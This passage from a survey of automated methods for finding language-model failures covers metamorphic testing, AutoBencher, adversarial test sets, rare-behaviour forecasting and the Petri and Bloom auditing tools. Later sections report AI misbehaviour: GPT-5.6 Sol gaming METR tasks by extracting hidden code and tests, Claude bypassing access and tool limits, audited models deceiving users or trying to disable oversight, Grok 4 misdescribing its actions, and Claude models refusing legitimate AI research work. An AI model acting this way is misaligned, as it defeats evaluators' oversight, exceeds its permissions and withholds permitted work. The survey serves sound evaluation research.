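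Li and colleagues tested a related method, TestHelix, on code. Several agents each write a set of tests and a solution, and TestHelix then runs each agent's tests on the other agents' solutions. A reviewer compares the tests with the written requirements, and the agents revise their work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent working alone correctly judged all ten hidden programs on 20.33% of tasks. Three agents with one set of tests picked at random reached 21.00%, and three that checked one another reached 27.67%. Extra attempts therefore helped little until the agents compared them. Kimi K3 improved by a similar amount. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain came from accepting more valid programs, so its tests would report fewer false failures. Using five agents instead of three added less than one percentage point. With either model, even the best version misjudged at least one program on about two-thirds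 of the tasks.

### Metamorphic tests

A tester can also do without a key. Metamorphic testing runs the target model on related inputs and checks whether its outputs are related as they should be. It uses a rule of the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f(x) is the model's output on input x. If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers should have the same meaning. If the date assistant answers 14 to one wording and 13 to another, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester needs no calendar to know it. The forecasting test described earlier, in which a model's probabilities had to fit together, works on the same principle.

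Cho and colleagues collected 191 such rules from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to their three models, in about 561,000 tests. The models broke the rule in 18% of the tests on average, ranging from 0% to 80% depending on the rule. They then read 967 of the violations and judged 62% to be real failures. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and rule, so the share of real failures among all violations could be different.

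The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. One rule, meant to introduce a harmless spelling mistake, changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. The similarity measure sometimes treated two ways of saying that the answer is unknown as different answers, and it counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, though both described Charles II's relation to Charles I. Comparison caused no false alarms when the model had to choose one of three fixed labels.

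Running the tests again didn't separate real failures from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind all 99,099 violations nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real failures recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input. A tester who kept only the violations that always recur would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the real failures, just as repeated testing favours questions with wrong answer keys.

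Metamorphic tests also miss most errors. According to the datasets' labels, the model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of the tests. In 27% of all tests, the answer was wrong but the rule still held, so the method caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers. Some of the labels are doubtful, especially in Re-DocRED, but on question answering the method caught an even smaller share, about one in eight.

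Metamorphic testing can miss errors that a model makes consistently. An assistant that ignores leap days will say there are 13 days from 20 February to 5 March in a leap year, when there are 14, however the tester phrases the question. A stricter rule, that the days from 20 February to 1 March and from 1 March to 5 March must add up to the whole interval, doesn't catch the error either, because the assistant answers 9, 4 and 13. Metamorphic testing is better at finding unstable answers, including some that labels missed. In 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the model broke the rule, often because it got the altered version wrong.

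### Auditing the failures

When none of these checks is reliable enough, people have to read the failures. Huang and colleagues report that a human evaluation confirmed the quality of ProbeLLM's questions and the reliability of its judge. The results of such an audit apply only to the models whose questions were checked. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to fail 56% of the tests written by the older Llama model, compared with 31% of those written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If its true error rate were 31% on both sets, about 36% of Llama's answer keys would have to be wrong. Only an audit of Llama's questions could show how much of the gap comes from wrong answer keys and how much from harder questions.

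The questions written for ProEval raise the same doubt. GPT-5 failed only 3.2% of the unguided maths questions, so at most about 3% of their answer keys were wrong, unless GPT-5 shared the generator's mistakes. Giving the generator chosen examples raised the failure rate to 20.5%. The new questions may have exposed more of GPT-5's errors, but the generator may also have written more questions that it couldn't answer correctly itself.

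An audit should therefore sample from the reported failures. In the example with 3% wrong keys and a 5% error rate, a random sample of 100 questions would contain about three wrong keys, and the tester might conclude that 97% of the test set was correctly keyed. In a random sample of 100 reported failures, about 36 would be false. If the search had reported 500 failures, the tester could then be 95% confident that between about 270 and 370 of them were real.

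The auditors should see each question exactly as the target model saw it, and answer it before they look at the key. They also need a way to settle disagreements. Two experts independently judged whether the original tests behind TestPrism were usable, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues had the experts discuss the disputed tasks and dropped any that remained in doubt.

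## How do automatically found failures compare with human-designed test sets?

An audit can show that most of the failures found by a search are real, but a person with the same time and money might have found more important ones. Comparing automatic searches with human-designed test sets takes several measures, because a test set can do well on one and badly on another. Coverage is the number of different failure modes the tests expose, novelty is how much they reveal that existing tests don't, and difficulty is how often even the best models fail. The tests also have to be valid and affordable, and they need to resemble ordinary use if the tester wants a failure rate. For example, a thousand leap-day questions would be valid, cheap and very hard for the date assistant, but they would expose only one failure mode.

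### People who write tests to break a model

People searched for models' errors by hand before language models could write the questions. Beat the Machine (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong, and paid most when the classifier was confident, so it targeted the errors that uncertainty measures miss. CheckList (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave testers a list of language skills, such as handling negation, and templates for writing many simple tests of each one. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) cites CheckList as evidence that models at the top of a leaderboard can fail simple tests of the skills the leaderboard covers.

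In other projects, people interact with the target model while writing test examples. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators tried to write examples that the model would misclassify and another person would get right. With suitable incentives, non-experts were very inventive at this. *Adversarial NLI* notes that ordinary examples are probably cheaper to collect, because this method needs an extra step to verify the examples. Dynabench turned the approach into a permanent platform where many people try to fool a model. In AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a language model suggests tests, and a person keeps and organises the good ones, which the language model then uses to suggest more.

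Questions written by people also have blind spots, so an automated search may find failures they miss. Bowman and Dahl argue that experts tend to focus on problems that researchers already study, while crowdworkers following simple guidelines write many repetitive, easy cases. Real users' questions have a different bias, because people mostly ask a product what they think it can answer.

### Counting clusters of failures

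Huang and colleagues compared the failures that ProbeLLM found with those from the five benchmarks that supplied its starting questions. They clustered each set of failures and counted the clusters. The numbers in brackets show how many failures ended up in a cluster, calculated from the average cluster sizes.

| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks | Clusters from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (121) | 10 (108) |
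| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (241) | 19 (239) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (228) | 11 (149) |
| Ministral-14B | 6 (150) | 18 (191) |

ProbeLLM produced at least two and a half times as many clusters for each of the four models, even though it had fewer failures to cluster for three of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that its failures are more varied and that the clusters describe them in finer detail.

The way ProbeLLM writes questions could produce much of the same result, though. Suppose a benchmark contains one leap-day question, one about the length of a month and one with an ambiguous date, and the date assistant fails all three. The failures have different causes, but a clustering algorithm would treat them as three isolated points. If ProbeLLM then writes ten variants of each question and the assistant fails those too, the algorithm would find three dense clusters, although the benchmark had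 already exposed all three failure modes. The benchmark counts are also hard to take literally, because Claude's 228 failures can hardly have only two causes. The algorithm probably grouped them by something broad, such as subject or question format.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues measured how much the two sources overlap. They mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks, so the larger source could not dominate, and clustered the mixture. Only a small fraction of the clusters contained failures from both sources, and many contained only ProbeLLM failures. The overlap was small even though a single benchmark failure was enough to make a cluster of ProbeLLM failures count as shared. ProbeLLM also starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong, which should increase the overlap.

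But the test can't distinguish new failure modes from new ways of writing questions. GPT-5.2 wrote all of ProbeLLM's questions, and the embedding includes the question as well as the description of the error. Questions by one writer may sit close together because of their length and style, and variants of the same question certainly will. Running the test on two human-made benchmarks would be a useful control. If MMLU and TruthfulQA also shared few clusters, a low overlap would be weak evidence that ProbeLLM found new failure modes. The boundaries between clusters also depend on the settings, as an earlier section described, so even if some failure modes are new, their number is uncertain.

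### AutoBencher's novelty and difficulty

*AutoBencher* avoids clustering and compares test sets by how a group of models scores on them. It defines

difficulty = 1 − accuracy of the best model,

so a set on which the best model gets 70% right has a difficulty of 0.30. For novelty, the program first predicts each model's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on existing sets, using a linear regression. Then

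novelty = 1 − rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies.

The novelty is 0 if the models rank in exactly the predicted order, which gives a rank correlation of 1, and about 1 if the predicted order is uncorrelated with the actual one.

The next table compares AutoBencher's sets with human-made ones, using 17 models. The human-made questions on history, economics and science come from MMLU.

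| Domain | Novelty: human-made | Novelty: AutoBencher | Difficulty: human-made | Difficulty: AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Maths | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Several languages | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline figures are that AutoBencher lowers the rank correlation by 27% and raises difficulty by 22%. These match the average gains, in percentage points, over history, economics and science alone. For questions in several languages, the human-made set was far harder, which contradicts the paper's claim that the improvements hold in every domain. Over all five domains, the average gain in difficulty is only six percentage points.

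The novelty comparison also favours AutoBencher. A set of school history questions from MMLU scores low on novelty partly because three other MMLU history sets can be used to predict its results. AutoBencher's economics set is about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, and its science set is about the Permian extinction. Results on almost any topic that narrow would be harder to predict. Narrow topics raise novelty but reduce coverage, since a few hundred questions about Fordism test very little of economics.

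A set can also score as highly novel because of noise. If every model guessed, for example, their ranking would be random. The program therefore also rewards sets that spread the models' scores apart, and it writes a larger set of questions once it has chosen a topic. The standard deviation of the novelty score was about 0.10 with 50 questions and about 0.04 with 300 to 500.

### When people write questions on the program's topics

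A question set might be hard because the program found a topic that models are weak on or because of how GPT-4 writes questions. To find out which, AutoBencher's developers asked crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia to write questions on the topics the program had found. In another experiment, GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing how models had done on earlier ones. The table gives averages over history, economics and science.

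| Who chose the topics | Who wrote the questions | Novelty | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (MMLU) | People | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4, without feedback | GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| AutoBencher, with feedback | Crowdworkers | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| AutoBencher, with feedback | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The topics account for more than half of the gain in novelty but only about a sixth of the gain in difficulty. Difficulty rose sharply only when the program used feedback to choose the topic and GPT-4 wrote the questions. GPT-4 may ask about finer details than crowdworkers do. Some of its questions are also vague. One is "What was a byproduct of Ford substantially increasing his workers' wages?" The expected answer is that the workers could afford to become customers, but "lower staff turnover" would also be a reasonable answer.

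The study also shows how much a model's apparent weaknesses depend on who or what writes the questions. Google's Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth or seventh of the 17 models on MMLU's history, economics and science questions. On AutoBencher's sets it came 16th in history, 15th in economics and 14th in science, and *AutoBencher* presents these low rankings as gaps in the model's knowledge. When crowdworkers wrote the questions, Gemini Pro again came 15th in economics, but it came eighth in history and fifth in science. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, came first on AutoBencher's economics set and seventh on the crowdworkers' version.

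The AutoBencher paper concludes that the failures don't depend on who writes the questions. This is a fair conclusion from the Fordism result, but the Permian extinction result shows only that Gemini Pro did badly on GPT-4's questions about it. The crowdworkers may have asked easier questions, but even so, "doesn't know about the Permian extinction" is too broad a description of the failure. It's worth having someone else write twenty questions on a topic before reporting it as weak.

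### Validity and cost at the same budget

An AutoBencher run costs about $15, while expert-written test sets often cost thousands of dollars. Its developers had people check the answers and found about 5% wrong, compared with 1% to 5% in human-made sets. In the ProbeLLM evaluation, people judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and 96.4% of the questions unambiguous. If the other 6.4% of reference answers are wrong, those errors could account for up to 17% of GPT-oss-20b's failures, since the model got 37% of its tests wrong.

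Automated tests can also cover topics that matter little to users. AutoBencher therefore keeps only topics whose Wikipedia articles have at least 500,000 views, except in maths and safety, where a person removes unsuitable topics. Crowdworkers rated its economics questions slightly more important than MMLU's, at 2.11 against 1.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. SEA, the Wikipedia search, has no such filter, so it can use its budget on minor artists' exhibitions. Page views are only a rough guide to ordinary use, because people may read about Fordism without ever asking an assistant about it.

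None of these comparisons gives people and programs the same budget. The crowdworker study comes closest, but its participants started from topics that the program had already found. A fair comparison would also include the cost of checking the failures. Suppose a program writes and runs a test for 10 cents, a person does it for $5, and the target model appears to fail half of each set of tests. With $500, the program can run 5,000 tests and the person 100, a ratio of 50 to one. If someone has to read every apparent failure at $2 each, the same $500 covers about 455 of the program's tests and 83 of the person's, and the ratio drops to about five and a half to one. If the program's failures were more repetitive than the person's, or more often turned out to be false, its remaining advantage could disappear.

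### The dispute over tests chosen to defeat a model

Suppose two date assistants each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of those errors are on the same questions. Both are 90% accurate. On a test set built from the first assistant's failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 60%. On a set built from the second assistant's failures, the scores are reversed. A tester can't use either set to estimate the assistants' error rates or to see that they are equally accurate.

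In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm called AFLite to remove easy examples from four existing test sets on inference and everyday reasoning. AFLite takes one model, the adversary, and trains many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the examples. It removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats this until few such examples remain. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 adversaries, then tested all the models on each filtered set.

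Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder test sets. On MNLI, an inference test with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, and models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly. The scores were all within about ten points of each other, so a few questions could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues point out that changes in ranking are partly to be expected on a hard test, because models that score close to chance finish in a nearly random order.

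AFLite also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed. These examples aren't necessarily mislabelled, but a comparison based mainly on them measures how models handle disputed cases.

Phang and colleagues also looked at Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, where people wrote the questions to defeat particular models. Both sets were harder for every model, and both showed signs of putting the targeted models at an extra disadvantage. With only two such sets, the evidence is weaker than for AFLite, but it suggests that the bias comes from selecting against one model, whether people or an algorithm do the selecting.

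Bowman and Dahl object to using such sets as benchmarks at all. A developer can raise a model's score by making it err on different questions from the adversary (the model used to select the questions), without making fewer errors, because the questions that would expose the new errors aren't in the set. Selection also removes questions that test skills the adversary has already mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills without its score falling. Any imperfect model, however good, would score zero on a benchmark made up of its own errors.

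Bowman and Dahl accept that benchmarks have become too easy. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%, though a simple calculation gives roughly twelve times. They want harder or much larger test sets, but with questions that cover the whole task and weren't chosen only because one model failed them.

Specifying what the failures will be used for resolves much of the dispute. A developer who wants to repair a model needs examples of its failures, even if they are unrepresentative. Bowman and Dahl themselves see a use for diagnostic sets that target specific kinds of failure. They also suggest competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different models, which treats the models more evenly because the search targets each one separately.

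Some evidence suggests that training on automatically found failures can help repair a model. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of questions they got right and questions ProbeLLM had shown they got wrong. The models improved on other failure-prone questions from ProbeLLM, with most of the gain coming from the first 150 to 200 examples. The test questions came from the same search as the training questions, so this is evidence only of repair close to the known failures. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same, so a developer can't rely on those benchmarks to track such repairs.

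### Do failures carry over to other models?

If most models shared their failures, a tester could search one model and reuse the results on the next. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Song and colleagues, who gave each model the questions that SEA had found for the others and measured how closely two models' results matched.

The results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.917 on the questions found for GPT-4o, but only 0.423 on the questions found for GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the small model to imitate the large one. A simpler possibility is that the small model lacks most of the facts that the large one lacks, and many others. Its failures would then include many questions that the large model can answer. If so, a tester can expect failures to carry over from a large model to its smaller relative more reliably than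 the other way round.

The correlations between model families were moderate, at 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. These figures may overstate how many gaps in knowledge the models share, because a vague question or a wrong answer key makes unrelated models fail together. Song and colleagues also mapped the errors, and those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini overlapped in culture and the arts. But some overlap was likely, because every search on the map began from the same paragraphs and moved to similar ones.

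Hard topics may transfer between models better than single questions do. AutoBencher searched for hard topics with three fairly weak models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. Two much stronger models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, got only about half of the resulting history questions right, compared with 93% of MMLU's. This isn't a clean test of transfer, because AutoBencher chose the final topics partly by how badly the best model did. But it shows that a search on cheaper models can produce a shortlist worth trying on an expensive one.

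Confident errors seem the least likely to transfer to other models. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model shared few of the mistakes that a Qwen model always repeated. A tester can start with one model's failures when testing another, but still needs to search again, because the new model will have failures that the old questions don't cover.

### Dividing the work

An automated search suits a developer who has a specific model to repair, an oracle that takes little effort to use, and the capacity to run thousands of tests. It can try more subjects than any team of writers and adapt to a new model within hours. People are better at deciding which failures matter, noticing that a question is unfair, and guessing the shared cause of failures on questions that seem unrelated, such as the date assistant's errors on century years.

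Estimating a model's error rate in ordinary use still requires a random or properly weighted sample, and ranking models requires questions that were not chosen because one of the models gets them wrong. If only found failures are available, pooling equal numbers from searches on every model in the comparison reduces the bias. AutoBencher similarly suggests combining sets from several generators, so that no one family of models writes all the questions, and using automated sets to complement human-made ones.

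The crowdworker study measured the clearest gain from combining automatic and human methods. The program's topics more than doubled the average novelty of human-written questions but made them only slightly harder. In science, the crowdworkers' questions were easier than MMLU's, even on the program's topics. A team with access to experts could have them write questions on the program's topics, which none of these studies tried.

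## What goes wrong when the target model is large and highly capable?

In most of the experiments described so far, the generator was stronger than the target model or had help that the target lacked, such as a source text or a program. The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger generator, so it must use a weaker model, or the target itself, to write questions that the target gets wrong and to recognise the wrong answers. Failures are also harder to find in the strongest models because these models tend to have restricted access, work on long tasks and fail rarely.

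### Checking answers the generator couldn't have given

A weaker model can catch a stronger one's errors when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the target for the factors. Multiplying the primes and checking the answer are both quick, but finding the factors can be beyond any computer. Such a failure isn't informative, though, because every model fails to factor a large enough number. A useful question has to be easy to check and the kind the target could be expected to get right.

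| Task for the target model | How a weaker tester can catch an error | What stays hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | Multiply the factors | Nothing |
| Write a program that sorts any list | Find one list that it sorts wrongly | That it sorts every list |
| Find contradictions in a contract | Plant one and see if the target reports it | Whether the contract has others |
| Plan ten years of research | No reliable way | Whether the plan is any good |

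A failure finder only needs to prove that outputs are wrong, which is easier than proving them right. For example, one badly sorted list proves that a sorting program is faulty, even if it sorted a thousand other lists correctly. But the check must make almost no mistakes, because as the target model makes fewer real errors, false alarms become a larger share of the failures found.

A judge weaker than the target model may rate a persuasive but bad research plan above a good one that it can't follow. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, assumes that people can't reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and the judge only has to settle the points they disagree on. Another is to split a task into parts small enough to check. The institute says researchers still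 need evidence on when such methods work, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them.

A weaker generator may also write valid questions that are too easy. In the ProEval experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only about half as many maths questions when a small model, rather than GPT-5, wrote them. Past results may not help much in choosing better questions, because ProEval's predictions depend on earlier models that resemble the target, and there may be no such models if the target is well ahead of the others.

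### Testing without token probabilities or reasoning

Companies that sell access to a model often hide its token probabilities and some of the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a report on an auditing tool described below, warns that the tool's score for unfaithful reasoning may be unreliable for this reason. A tester who sees only the answers can still ask each question repeatedly and measure how well the answers agree.

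The target model has to write 100,000 answers to produce ten samples for each of 10,000 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. The table assumes that each question is 200 tokens long, which adds $100 to each total, and that the provider charges for hidden reasoning as output.

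| Tokens per answer, including reasoning | Total output tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 million | $250 |
| 500 | 50 million | $1,600 |
| 5,000 | 500 million | $15,100 |

Asking each question once would cost a tenth as much. Grouping the answers by meaning can take another 450,000 comparisons.

Sampling in two stages reduces the number of answers the target model has to write. The tester could take three answers to every question, then seven more only where the first three differ. If they differ on 20% of 10,000 questions, the target writes 44,000 answers instead of the 100,000 needed to answer every question ten times. But two-stage sampling also misses more uncertainty. If the model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, three samples all match that answer 51% of the time (0.8³), while ten do so only 11% of the time. Neither plan finds errors that the model repeats every time.

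Some evaluators negotiate better access. OpenAI let METR, an organisation that tests AI models, see GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for an evaluation in June 2026. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to review and approve the resulting post. METR (2026) reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but cautions readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

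### When an agent cheats

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a tester may wait hours for one result. If each attempt takes eight hours, a 20-round search like SEA's takes almost a week, even if all the attempts in a round run at once, because each round depends on the results of the previous one.

When an agent cheats, it can also be unclear whether it failed. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected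 answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. To see why the scoring matters so much, suppose a model makes 40 attempts at long tasks, solves 10 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 10. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester drops those attempts. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so its horizon would be below, above or equal to the length of these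 tasks, respectively.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating assumes that, without cheating, they would have succeeded as often as the rest. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

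A failure search can record two results for each attempt, whether the agent reached the goal and whether it broke a rule. The tester can then separate failures caused by inability from those where the agent took a forbidden shortcut. The tester still has to write clear rules. METR notes that the prompt and the wording of a task may affect how often a model cheats.

Rule-breaking also occurs outside METR's tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. An oracle that checked only the final answer could pass an agent that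 fetched the right page in a forbidden way.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A failure that occurs once in ten million questions could turn up within days in a popular product, but a tester would need about 30 million random questions for a 95% chance of seeing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

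Their method uses the probability that a query produces a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying. Such small probabilities vary between queries, and the highest ones tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. The forecast works as follows:

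1. Draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. To predict the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

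The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the largest of many random values often follows one of three distributions. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, forms a straight line on this scale.

A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the highest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities is 0.01% and the tenth highest is 0.0001%. One query in 100 reaches at least the tenth-highest value, so that value estimates the highest probability among 100 queries. From 100 queries to 1,000, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The table extends this pattern from these two points alone, rather than from a line through all ten.

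| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 queries once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at all would have been below 0.2%. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces it about once in 15 attempts. Even if each query had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, running a million of them would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

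Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores.

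Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but requires access to token probabilities. Without that access, the tester has to sample answers repeatedly and count how often the behaviour occurs, and a query with a probability of 0.01% produces it only about once in 10,000 answers. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. To reduce the sampling, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries whose probabilities are unlikely to be among the ten highest.

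The forecast breaks down if the worst inputs in use differ in kind from the worst in the sample. Suppose the date assistant always fails on intervals that span February 1900, and one question in 50,000 involves such an interval. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of containing none, and a line fitted to its small errors on ordinary dates can't predict a failure with a different cause. Users can also change their queries after release, especially if they are trying to misuse the model. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues could check covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, but a billion queries is a million times as many as a sample of 1,000. The tester also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can't find unknown failure modes.

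The forecast can still help a tester choose a generator. In another experiment, a tester could spend a fixed amount of computing on queries from a strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or on 10 to 100 times as many from the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sometimes the larger set from Haiku contained the more dangerous query. Following the forecast gave the better generator 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

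### Automated audits with Petri and Bloom

Developers now use one language model to test another for behaviours such as deception in long simulated conversations. Anthropic has released two tools for this, Petri and Bloom. In both, an auditor model plays the user and generates the results of the target's tool calls, and a judge model acts as the oracle.

| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher writes | Instructions for each scenario | A description of one behaviour |
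| What the auditor generates | A conversation that adapts to the target's replies | Many scenarios, then a conversation for each |
| What the judge scores | 36 qualities, such as deception of the user | How strongly the behaviour appears, from 1 to 10 |
| Main purpose | Finding unexpected behaviour | Measuring how often a known behaviour occurs |

Petri's auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, which avoids repeating a long task. For its first trial, Anthropic wrote 111 scenarios and ran them on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. The audits found deception, attempts to disable oversight and help with misuse. Some models also reported their fictional employers to outsiders, even for harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean. These models may have been responding more to familiar patterns in the story than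 to any wrongdoing.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, while Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misdescribing them. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so a clean audit can overstate its safety.

The auditor's abilities limit what Petri can test. In October 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, and that an auditor might not be able to simulate complex software or large calculations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused itself with the target in about 10% of conversations. Newer auditors may do better, but they also face stronger targets. As a judge, GPT-5 gave several OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did. When a judge scored the same conversations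 twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that the judge scores 7 or higher. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested this measure on Claude models they had instructed to show ten odd behaviours, such as forming emotional bonds with users. The measure distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. It didn't in the tenth because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. That figure may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, since Gupta and colleagues had refined its instructions while working with Claude models.

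The elicitation rate is a kind of search error rate, so it depends on how the auditor conducts the conversations. With GPT-5 as the auditor, one altered model scored only one point higher than the ordinary model for the behaviour it was told to show, compared with about six points higher with other auditors. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the settings with any result.

Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results don't depend on an AI developer. UK AISI uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) describes tests in which four leading models worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. None had a confirmed case of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently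 refused to do the work. A refusal gives the tester no evidence about what the model would have done if it had taken part.

Developers combine such audits with many other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its September report on pre-release testing, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In longer conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the same risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Even a developer with automated audits can therefore learn of important failures by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment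 may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

### Eliciting bad contexts

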